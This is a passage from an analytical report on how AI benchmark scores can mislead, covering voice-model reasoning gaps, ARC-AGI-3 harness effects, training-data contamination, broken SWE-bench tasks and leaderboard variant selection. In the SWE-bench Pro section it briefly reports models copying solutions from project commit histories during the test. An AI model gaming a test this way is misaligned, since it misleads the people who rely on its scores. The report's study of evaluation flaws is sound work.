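| GPT‑4o | Text | 10.4% | 16.5% | 1.0 |
| LiveAnswer (GPT‑5 with a voice) | Speech | 59.1% | 27.0% | 10.5 |
| GPT‑5, low effort | Text | 74.8% | 51.7% | 4.5 |

Lin and colleagues emphasize the gap of almost 69 points in mathematics between GPT‑5 and GPT‑realtime, OpenAI's voice model. They suspect the gap arises because a voice model must start speaking almost at once. A text model can try several approaches and discard the bad ones before it answers, but a voice model cannot take back what it has already said. Mishearing seems to matter less, since GPT‑4o scored similarly when it received the questions as text.

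The GPT‑4o result also suggests that most of the gap has little to do with sound. GPT‑4o received the questions as text and scored only 4 points more than GPT‑realtime in mathematics. The other 64 points are the difference between GPT‑4o, which lacks extended reasoning, and a text model that has it. Lin and colleagues chose the most accurate text models for comparison, and they acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of modality because the systems differ in design and training.

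The team's LiveAnswer system supports this reading. GPT‑5 does the reasoning and a smaller model turns it into speech. The system recovered 53 of the 69 points in mathematics but required a ten-second wait. It scored almost nothing on the long conversations, where answers must match the original wording exactly, because the smaller model paraphrased.

The evidence on thinking time is weaker. Audio Flamingo 3, an open voice model, took 15 seconds with its thinking mode on and 2.4 with it off, and did no better. But it solved none of the mathematics problems in either mode, so the result is weak evidence of whether a strong reasoner would benefit from more time.

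All these figures describe systems from September 2025, and OpenAI has released several stronger text models since. If the gap came mainly from the model behind the voice, it should shrink whenever a company builds its voice system on a better reasoning model and users accept the delay. The 69-point figure should therefore not be used as an estimate of the gap in late 2026.

### Whether images improve reasoning in text

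If training on images or sound also improved reasoning in text, adding either would count as progress even if reasoning is the measure. Results in the 2024 paper that introduced MMStar seem to be evidence of such an improvement. The paper compared models that accept images with the language models they were built on, without giving the images to either. Monkey‑Chat averaged 39.5 percent across six visual benchmarks, while Qwen‑7B, its underlying language model, averaged 25.3 percent.

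Most of that 14-point gain probably has nothing to do with reasoning. When the researchers first showed Qwen‑7B two solved examples, so that it would answer in the right form and refuse less often, its average rose to 35.4 percent. Some of the remaining 4 points may come from test questions that leaked into the image training data, which the researchers suspect happened with several models. Google's Gemini Pro averaged 41.4 percent as a text model but only 38.2 percent in its vision version without images. The questions also came from visual tests, which are a poor measure of reasoning in text.

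A proper test of whether training on images improves reasoning about text would be to train two copies of a model, add images to the training of only one, and give both the same held-out text problems. If both copies use the same amount of computation, the one with images trains on less text, but if both train on the same text, it gets more training overall. The evidence for transfer would be convincing if the copy trained on images did better in both cases.

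There is better evidence that reasoning helps with images. In *Seeing Is Solving*, the best reasoning models solved around 55 percent of the problems when they had the figures, while models without extended reasoning scored in the mid-30s to low 40s. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the ten-option version of MMMU‑Pro rose from 42.7 to 55.0 percent when Yue and colleagues asked it for a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, GPT‑4o gained 14 points in technology and engineering but less than 2 in art and design.

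### What a fair test holds constant

A model's score on image questions alone doesn't show whether its errors come from vision or reasoning, just as a wrong answer to an ARC puzzle doesn't show whether the model misread the grid. To separate the two, a tester has to keep the model and the question fixed and change only the form of the evidence. *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need* proposes a strict version of this test for images, in which the same text-only model always gives the final answer and the same grader marks it. Only the source of the visual evidence changes, with the model receiving no visual evidence, the output of simple tools, or another model's description.

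Several comparisons together would locate a failure:

| What the model receives | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| The question alone | How far knowledge and guessing go |
| The question with a blank or wrong image | Whether the model uses what is in the picture |
| The question with a correct written description | Whether it can reason once it has the facts |
| The question with the image | Whether it can get the facts for itself |

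*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) includes blank images and wrong images, some from the same field as the question and some from elsewhere. *VRIQ* (2026) supplies verified descriptions. If a model fails with a floor plan but succeeds with a description of it, its difficulty is with perception, provided the description doesn't do the reasoning. A list of walls and shaded areas leaves the model to work out which rooms the tenant may sublet, whereas "The tenant may sublet rooms 2 and 3" gives away the answer.

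Instructions, answer options, tools and the reasoning allowance also have to stay the same. In the tests above, changing the instructions, the options or the reasoning allowance moved some models' scores by more than 10 points. For speech, the tester would need to run one model in both forms and give it equal time before it has to answer. Anyone comparing an old model with a new one should run the text-only control on both, because a new model that has only gained knowledge will score higher with or without the pictures.

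## Memory, tools and the software around the model

On a long task, the harness determines what a model can remember from one step to the next and which tools it can use. The clearest evidence of how much this matters comes from ARC‑AGI‑3, ARC Prize's successor to its two sets of grid puzzles. In late 2026, GPT‑6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on it in one harness and 100 percent in another. The harnesses differed in how much of its earlier work the model could still see, and neither gave it outside information about the test.

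### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched the ARC‑AGI‑3 test in March 2026. The player is given a simple game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. On each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions do not help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

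The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, which are deliberately easier than the rest. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models and reserves another 55 for its competition. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on first sight.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on how many levels it completes:

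level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level. The ratio cannot exceed 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut does not distort the result. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on up to 5. Suppose people need 20 actions on every level, and a model completes three of the five:

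- Level 1 in 20 actions scores 1.
- Level 2 in 25 actions scores 0.64.
- Level 3 in 40 actions scores 0.25.
- Levels 4 and 5 score 0.

The game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 20 percent, although the model finished more than half the levels. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

Reasoning and tool calls do not count as actions, so a model can compute for as long as its budget allows before each move. The score measures how much experience of the game the model needed. This is close to what Chollet wanted to measure in 2019, though the score still does not account for what the model learned in training.

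### From half a percent to 30

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.5 percent, and GPT‑5.4 scored 0.2 percent. Their successors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT‑5.5, scored 0.18 percent and 0.43 percent. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, at the human pace, would have scored 6.7 percent.

ARC Prize examined 160 replays and reasoning records from those two later models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The most common failure was noticing what a control did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth move that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never planned to rotate the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and sometimes completed a level by luck and carried a wrong theory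 into the next.

Scores rose quickly in the summer. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5 percent, GPT‑5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent on 24 July. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan with less help. OpenAI explained its own model's low score differently.

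### What the two settings do

On 29 July, OpenAI reported that two settings had roughly tripled GPT‑5.6 Sol's score. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the private reasoning that a model writes before each action. ARC Prize's harness deleted this text after every move but kept the moves themselves and the brief notes Sol had attached to them. If Sol had worked out that a key must match the shape of a door but had not put that in its notes, it had to work it out again on the next turn.

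The second setting, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary. ARC Prize's harness instead dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game is a 64-by-64 grid, which takes at least 4,096 characters, so the history could hold at most about 42 of them. Some levels take people around 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of a level while the model was still playing it.

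With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI says Sol wrote less because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before every move. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

Because the formula squares efficiency, the score can triple with a smaller gain in efficiency. If Sol had completed the same levels both times, cutting its actions by about 41 percent would have been enough. In the six-level game, it also completed levels it had failed before, so the improvement probably came from both using fewer actions and completing more levels.

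The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2, but those scores come from different games. Opus 5's score is from the harder semi-private set, on which Sol had scored 7.8 percent without the settings. If the settings raised Sol's score by the same proportion there, it would reach about 22 percent, still below Opus 5's.

In a reply that The Decoder added to its article, Chollet said that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are not allowed. General settings are acceptable if the company did not develop them for ARC‑AGI‑3 and offers them to all users of its API, the interface through which other software calls the model. Chollet acknowledged that companies would then test under different settings, but thought this tolerable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

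Chollet's distinction fits the 2019 definition of intelligence well. A harness that contains a strategy for the games gives the system prior knowledge that its developer worked out, whereas a setting that summarizes any long conversation adds no knowledge of them. Outsiders can easily check whether a setting is open to everyone, but much less easily that nobody tuned it for ARC‑AGI‑3.

### GPT‑6 Astra in two harnesses

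When OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. What it now called the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing context, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores on the 55 semi-private games, and the cost of each run, at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Dividing each run's cost by 55 gives the cost per game:

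| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost per game, Standard | Cost per game, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |

Reasoning effort made hardly any difference in the Provider Adapter but a large difference in the Standard harness, where Astra, oddly, did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. One possible explanation is that a model with private reasoning turned off reasons in its visible reply, which the harness can carry forward. With low effort, some of that reasoning would move into the private text that the harness deletes.

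In the bottom row, the Provider Adapter raised the score by 61.5 points even with effort at "none", where there should be little private reasoning to retain. Most of that gain presumably came from keeping and condensing the history of the game, so that setting may matter more than retaining reasoning.

The better harness was also cheaper at every level. In runs where the game was solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens. Even so, the 99.9 percent run cost about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

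With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after models could finish the games. It called the result a major milestone but not proof of AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

### The model's share and the harness's share

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9 percent. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that news coverage widely compared this with GPT‑5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the other harness. The table below compares the two conditions. Its December figures for GPT‑6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and its Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2, come from Faisal.

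| Model | Games | Standard | With retained reasoning and compaction, or the company's equivalent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 30.2% | – | – |
| GPT‑6 Astra (max effort) | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
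| GPT‑6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |

The second figure for Fable 5.2 rests on an inference, because ARC Prize lists the model's 97.72 percent in a results table whose single ARC‑AGI‑3 column does not name the harness. That column mixes Argon's Provider Adapter score with Opus 5's Standard score, so reading it as a trend overstates how much the models themselves improved.

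Constantin is right that comparing 99.9 with 7.8 is unfair, but the headline goes too far. In the Standard harness, the score rose by 55 points from Sol to Astra at maximum effort, and changing Astra's harness added another 36. The shares depend on which change is counted first. If Sol would have reached about 22 percent on the semi-private games with the two settings, as estimated above, the harness accounts for only about 15 of the 91 points and the model for 76. Either way, the new model accounts for more of the gain than the new harness.

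Better models and better memory also seem to reinforce each other. Sol scored only 38.3 percent on the easier games even with both settings. Astra scored above 96 percent on the harder ones at every level of effort. The settings kept a record of what the model had worked out, and Astra had worked out more that was useful.

For models released close together, the harness can matter more than the model. In the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT‑6.2 Astra by 11 points and Argon by 31. With the companies' own settings, all three fall within 2.5 points of one another and GPT‑6.2 Astra comes first, so which model appears to reason best depends on the harness.

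### Whether the Standard harness stayed the same

Comparing models within one harness is fair only if the harness stays the same, and this one changed. In March, its instructions said that the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced new wording that explicitly invites the model to include context to carry forward, so later models got a clearer hint to take notes. It is hard to say how much this helped, because new models arrived at the same time as the new wording, but it can hardly explain a rise from half a percent to more than 60%.

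Testing budgets also changed. Opus 4.8 exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 testing limit on the semi-private games, and ARC Prize said it would cap the cost of each game in future. Astra's six Standard runs cost between $26,098 and $49,791 each, so ARC Prize evidently allowed far more than the earlier limit. Some weaker models might have scored higher with that much money, though a model that has misunderstood a game mostly uses extra turns to repeat its mistakes.

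Reasoning effort differed too. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testing window was short and that Opus 5 was tested on ARC‑AGI‑3 only at the "high" setting, while Sol's 7.8 percent came from "max". Astra scored 54.8 percent at "high", so a fairer comparison puts it about 25 points ahead of Opus 5 instead of 33. Even this is approximate, since each company decides what "high" means.

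In July there was also a dispute over whether using the same harness was fair to every company. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already had. If so, Opus 5's lead over Sol came partly from a difference in harness, even though both scores appear under the same heading.

### Adding tools

Retained reasoning and compaction let a model use its own earlier work, while tools do part of the work for it. The ARC‑AGI‑3 launch report includes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on two games, with and without a harness from Duke University. ARC Prize says a similar system writes and runs Python code, treating each game as a programming problem.

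| Game | Opus 4.6 alone | Opus 4.6 with the Duke harness |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of TR87 | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ARC Prize concluded from the model's strong performance on TR87 that the text format of the pictures was not what held it back. It also concluded that harnesses engineered for some games do not carry over to others, because the same harness did not help on BP35. The first conclusion is sound for TR87. The second is less secure, because the researchers had aimed their harnesses at three other games, and TR87 is not among the ones the report names. The harness may therefore have carried over to TR87 but not to BP35. Two games are too few to show how often it would help.

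ARC Prize has stronger evidence that a harness can supply the answers. It published a harness that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. The score doesn't measure any model's ability, because no model's reasoning is involved.

A harness can also help a model reason without giving it answers. ARC Prize tested Astra in a research harness called PRO‑LONG, where it could run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened on the screen. Nobody had told it that the game had guards. Astra wrote the programs itself, so they are partly evidence of how well it understood the game, but they also did searching that a person would have had to do in their head.

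The ARC‑AGI‑3 competition shows how well a small model can perform with tools. Tufa Labs won an interim prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, and later won the competition with a score of 72.56 percent. That is slightly above GPT‑6.2 Astra's score in the Standard harness, though the competition used a different set of hidden games. Few people would conclude that Tufa Labs has the better general reasoner, because its entry, unlike Astra, was built for these games.

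### Testing a model or a system

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who proposed the ten-faculty profile, argue for testing the whole system. They point out that companies often do not disclose what happens inside their products, and that the parts may not be separable. Testing the model alone would also be a poor measure of how the product performs with its tools. They add that the human brain also has modules with different but connected functions, so AI systems are not unusual in having parts.

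Burnell and colleagues concede that this awkwardly makes a model's intelligence depend on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the web during a history test, the test no longer measures what it remembers. At a minimum, they require that people taking the same test get the same tools as the system.

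ARC Prize argues for testing models in isolation so that their scores can be compared. If each company brings its own harness, a higher score may reflect better engineering around the model, which can contain a great deal of human ingenuity. The foundation also holds that a future AGI should be able to approach a new task without outside help designed for that task, as the foundation's human testers did.

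Under DeepMind's rule about equal tools, the Provider Adapter score is fairly clearly the better of the two ARC‑AGI‑3 scores for comparing models with people, even though ARC Prize bases its comparisons of companies on the other. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so a run with Python is not a fair comparison with people. But they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and retained reasoning gives a model something closer to this kind of memory than to a calculator.

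The Standard harness is not quite neutral between models either. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and the Standard harness removes that reasoning. A model does well there if it writes down what it will need later. Astra did this well, using its own compact algebraic shorthand. Taking good notes is a real ability that helps with any task too long for the context window. But if note-taking explains the gap between Argon's 49.8 percent and Fable 5.2's 81.2 percent, the Standard score is a poor measure of how well each model works out the rules of a game.

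The Standard harness is still worth running because it separates the leading models, which all score close to 100 percent with the companies' own settings. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, so readers can choose the one that answers their question, provided that nobody compares models using scores from different settings.

The two settings are an awkward case for the reasoning view. They are features in the ordinary sense, since a developer can switch them on without changing the model's parameters. Yet they greatly improved performance on new problems, which is the kind of improvement a feature must produce to count as progress on that view. Someone who holds it can either credit the system with better reasoning or say that the settings revealed reasoning the model could already do. The second description fits Sol better, because it had been working out parts of each game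 all along and the harness kept deleting the results.

The line between model and harness has also moved before. ARC Prize's report notes that chain of thought began as a prompting technique that outside researchers used with GPT‑3. OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too. It already treats any tools a company runs behind its API as part of the model, because it cannot see them. If companies move compaction behind the API and give outsiders no way to turn it off, outsiders will no longer be able to test the model without it.

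## Contamination and training to the test

Even when two models take a test in the same harness, the newer one can score higher without being more able, because it has already met some of the questions. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data. The model gets 95 percent of those right and 60 percent of the rest, so its score is:

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%

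If an older model had the same ability and no leaked questions, it would score 60, and the seven-point gain would be false. The inflation shrinks as ability rises, so a model that can solve 90 percent of fresh questions would score 91 with the same leak. If two successive models had both trained on that fifth of the questions, and true ability rose from 60 to 90 percent, the scores would rise only from 67 to 91. Contamination can therefore understate progress. It can also overstate progress when the newer model has seen more of the test, which is a real risk with public questions because copies of them accumulate on the web.

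### How scores rise without the ability

The simplest form of contamination is an exact copy of a test question in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data. They report that its reinforcement-learning data contained, word for word, at least 49.5 percent of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The developers had screened their data, and have since fixed the error.

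A paraphrase or translation of a test question can reveal as much as the question itself while sharing hardly any of its text. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also lists fragments of solutions, online discussions and text written by other models as sources of leakage. Developers can also train a model on new problems in the style of a test. This leaks no questions, and the model does learn something, but it may learn the test's patterns more than the ability the test is meant to measure.

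The remaining routes involve selection. A company can test many versions of a model and release the one that scores best, or run many benchmarks and publish the favorable ones. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and random error in the measured change has a standard deviation of two points on each of ten benchmarks. The three largest gains will average about two points.

In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models. At least one company had scored above 80 percent on 27 of them, and most of the other 25 dated from 2025. The three companies had few benchmarks in common, and they tended to stop reporting a benchmark once their scores on it were high, which makes it hard to follow results on one test across several years. Dropping a saturated test can be innocent, and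 the study does not show that anyone hid bad results.

### What the detection methods miss

Developers usually screen training data for text that overlaps with test questions, such as a shared run of 13 words or 50 characters. Spiesberger and colleagues tried such filters on training examples that used different words to pose the same task as a test question or supply the key to it. The best single filter removed 6.5 percent of the matches for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. All the filters together removed 10.9 percent of the CodeForces matches and only 0.6 percent of those for MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. Outsiders can't run even this check on most frontier models, because the companies keep their training data private.

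A tester can also check for contamination using only the model, by giving it the start of a question and seeing whether it can complete the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave two small open models the first 60 percent of each problem in several mathematics sets. The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5‑Math‑7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
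|---|---|---|
| MATH‑500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen correctly answered 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH‑500 problems, though many of them can't be solved without the missing part. On truncated problems from a version of LiveMathBench released after the model, it correctly answered 2 percent.

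This memorization had already misled researchers. Several studies had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH‑500 even when reinforcement learning rewarded their answers at random. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady gains. The comparison is imperfect because long arithmetic expressions are a different type of problem from those in MATH‑500, as well as being new. But together with the completions, it makes memorization the most likely explanation for the gains from random rewards.

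A model that completes a test question has almost certainly seen it, but failing to complete it doesn't rule out contamination, because the model may have learned from a paraphrase. Other methods look for subtler signs of familiarity, such as unusual confidence in the wording. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* and found that the signs faded during reinforcement learning while the inflated scores remained. For models that already reasoned at length, most methods did little better than guessing. A clean result from such a detector is therefore very weak evidence that a current frontier model is uncontaminated.

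Testers can also compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff. But the newer questions may be harder, and there are often too few of them for a reliable comparison. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so a model whose true accuracy is about 55 percent on two years' exams would still show a gap of 13 points or more by chance roughly a third of the time.

### GSM1k and matched tests

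The more careful approach is to write a new test that matches the old one. GSM8k is a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems that had become a standard test of reasoning by 2024. That year a team at Scale AI, a data company, wrote 1,205 new problems to match it and called the set GSM1k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, describe the steps:

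1. Human writers saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps, without help from a language model.
2. Other people solved each problem independently, and the team discarded it if the answers differed.
3. The team selected problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

The new problems were a good match for those in GSM8k. People shown four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models whose training data predated GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

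Accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new problems, and most versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse. The frontier models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Even the overfitted models could reason to some extent. Phi‑2 dropped 6 percent but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Leaked questions were probably only part of the reason for the drop in scores. Models that more readily produced GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest, and one of the most overfitted models showed little sign of having seen the questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on similar problems, or chosen the version of a model that scored best on the benchmark.

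The frontier result does not show that those models' scores on harder tests were free of contamination, because GSM8k was easy for them. As in the worked example, a model that can already solve nearly every problem gains almost nothing from a leak. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation for the lack of a gap, since Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without one, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

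Later matched tests have given mixed results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a question-answering study in which models scored as much as 16 points higher on a public set than on a matched private one. By contrast, *GIM* (2026) rated 47 model configurations separately on public and private questions, and the two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.97. Unmatched sets are harder to interpret. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models scored 3.8 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Gaps of a few points can come from chance differences between the question sets.

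### Contamination by paraphrase

A matched test can also miss contamination altogether, because training on some of a benchmark's questions can raise scores on questions the model has never seen. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on versions of half the questions in MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, and then tested it on both halves. They used TrueDetective, another test built on mystery stories, as a control.

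| Training material | MuSR, half used in training | MuSR, other half | TrueDetective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Newly generated versions | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |

Olmo 3 gained about 20 points on MuSR questions it had not trained on but did not improve on the control, TrueDetective. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, since the model had apparently learned little beyond how to do MuSR questions. However, Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there.

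Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped and sometimes lowered scores. Reworded MBPP problems, however, also raised the score on a different programming test, HumanEval, from 55.3 to 67 percent, which looks more like a real gain in skill.

Spiesberger and colleagues also searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and 1 percent of its pretraining data for reworded equivalents of benchmark problems. They found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 76 percent of the CodeForces problems. From the MBPP matches, they estimated a natural rate of about four equivalents per question in every 10,000 training examples. Adding MuSR equivalents at that rate raised three models' scores on unseen questions by 10 to 11 points.

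The "natural" rate is too high for MuSR. It comes from simple programming exercises, which are common online, while Olmo 3's data contained no MuSR equivalents. Since the researchers duplicated 125 questions at once, MuSR-like problems made up 5 percent of the training set, and the models went through that set ten times. Part of the gap in the Olmo run also arose because the clean model got worse. The experiment shows that paraphrases can inflate scores substantially, but 10 points is not an estimate of how much they inflate any company's results.

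If progress means better reasoning, training to the test inflates scores, because the gain does not carry over to new problems. Someone who judges progress by usefulness could still accept the gain when the test closely resembles the job. A model that has practised on thousands of invoice disputes and can now settle them is more useful, even if that skill is narrow.

### SWE‑bench Verified and its replacements

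OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaner version of an existing coding test. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check the fix. The score became standard in model announcements. By February 2026, the best result had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI investigated why progress had slowed.

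Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4 percent, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Some hidden tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to bugs that the task did not describe. If all of the roughly 82 faulty tasks were impossible as written, a model that had never seen the solutions could score at most about 84 percent on the full benchmark.

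Some of the tasks were in the models' training data. GPT‑5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of at least some tasks. Contamination and overly narrow tests also reinforced each other, since a model that has memorized the original solution can pass a test that rejects other correct ones. GPT‑5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", and the model's chain of thought mentioned that the project had added such an option around that version.

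OpenAI stopped reporting the score. It selected its examples of recall and did not estimate how many points exposure had added, so the audit does not show that the earlier rise did not reflect real improvement. But differences of a few points near the top were no longer informative.

OpenAI recommended SWE‑bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. By that estimate, a model scoring 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, which is possible because some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent.

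Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE‑bench Pro for another reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Checking the training data could not have caught this, because the models found the answers during the test.

Newer coding tests rely more on grading criteria written specifically for them. For the FrontierCode series, from the coding company Cognition, maintainers of open-source projects wrote criteria for whether they would accept a change. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 percent on the previous version and 45.5 on the new one, while Meta's Muse Wonder scored 47 and 24.3, so the gap between them grew from about 8 points to 21. These uneven falls show how much the apparent gap between two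 models can depend on the age of the test. They are not evidence that anyone trained for the old version, and the new tasks are harder, which could spread the models out by itself.

### The best of 27 variants

On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, people submit a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, so there is no answer key to leak. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could privately test unreleased models there and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

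A company that tests several models and publishes only the best score gains an advantage from luck alone. If it tested 27 identical models and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different candidates for another release scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize.

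LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. It calculated that testing 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena would label the score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

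LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the luck. It is also right that the result of the paper's simulation depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. But fresh votes do not remove an advantage that comes from a real difference in style, such as one variant flattering voters more than the others do. LMArena considers it good that companies can find the model people prefer, which is reasonable for a test of preference, but a higher score on that test does not show that a model reasons better.

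Willison objected that LMArena's first public replies had ignored the discarded scores. Publishing those scores would show whether a company's models had improved in general or only one of many attempts had done well. This would make comparisons between releases much fairer, with little burden on LMArena.

### Whether feature tests suffer equally

Contamination doesn't affect whether a model has a feature, such as the ability to accept a million tokens, and any customer can check for it. But tests of how well the model uses that feature are open to most of the same problems as tests of reasoning.

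Memorized answers are useless on artificial long-context tasks when a tester hides new facts in new filler every time. But a developer can use the same kind of generator to make training examples. The MuSR experiment shows how much this could matter, since newly generated versions helped almost as much as exact copies. When a model's score on finding the right one of eight similar passages doubles within months, readers cannot tell from the score alone how much of the gain came from practice on that format.

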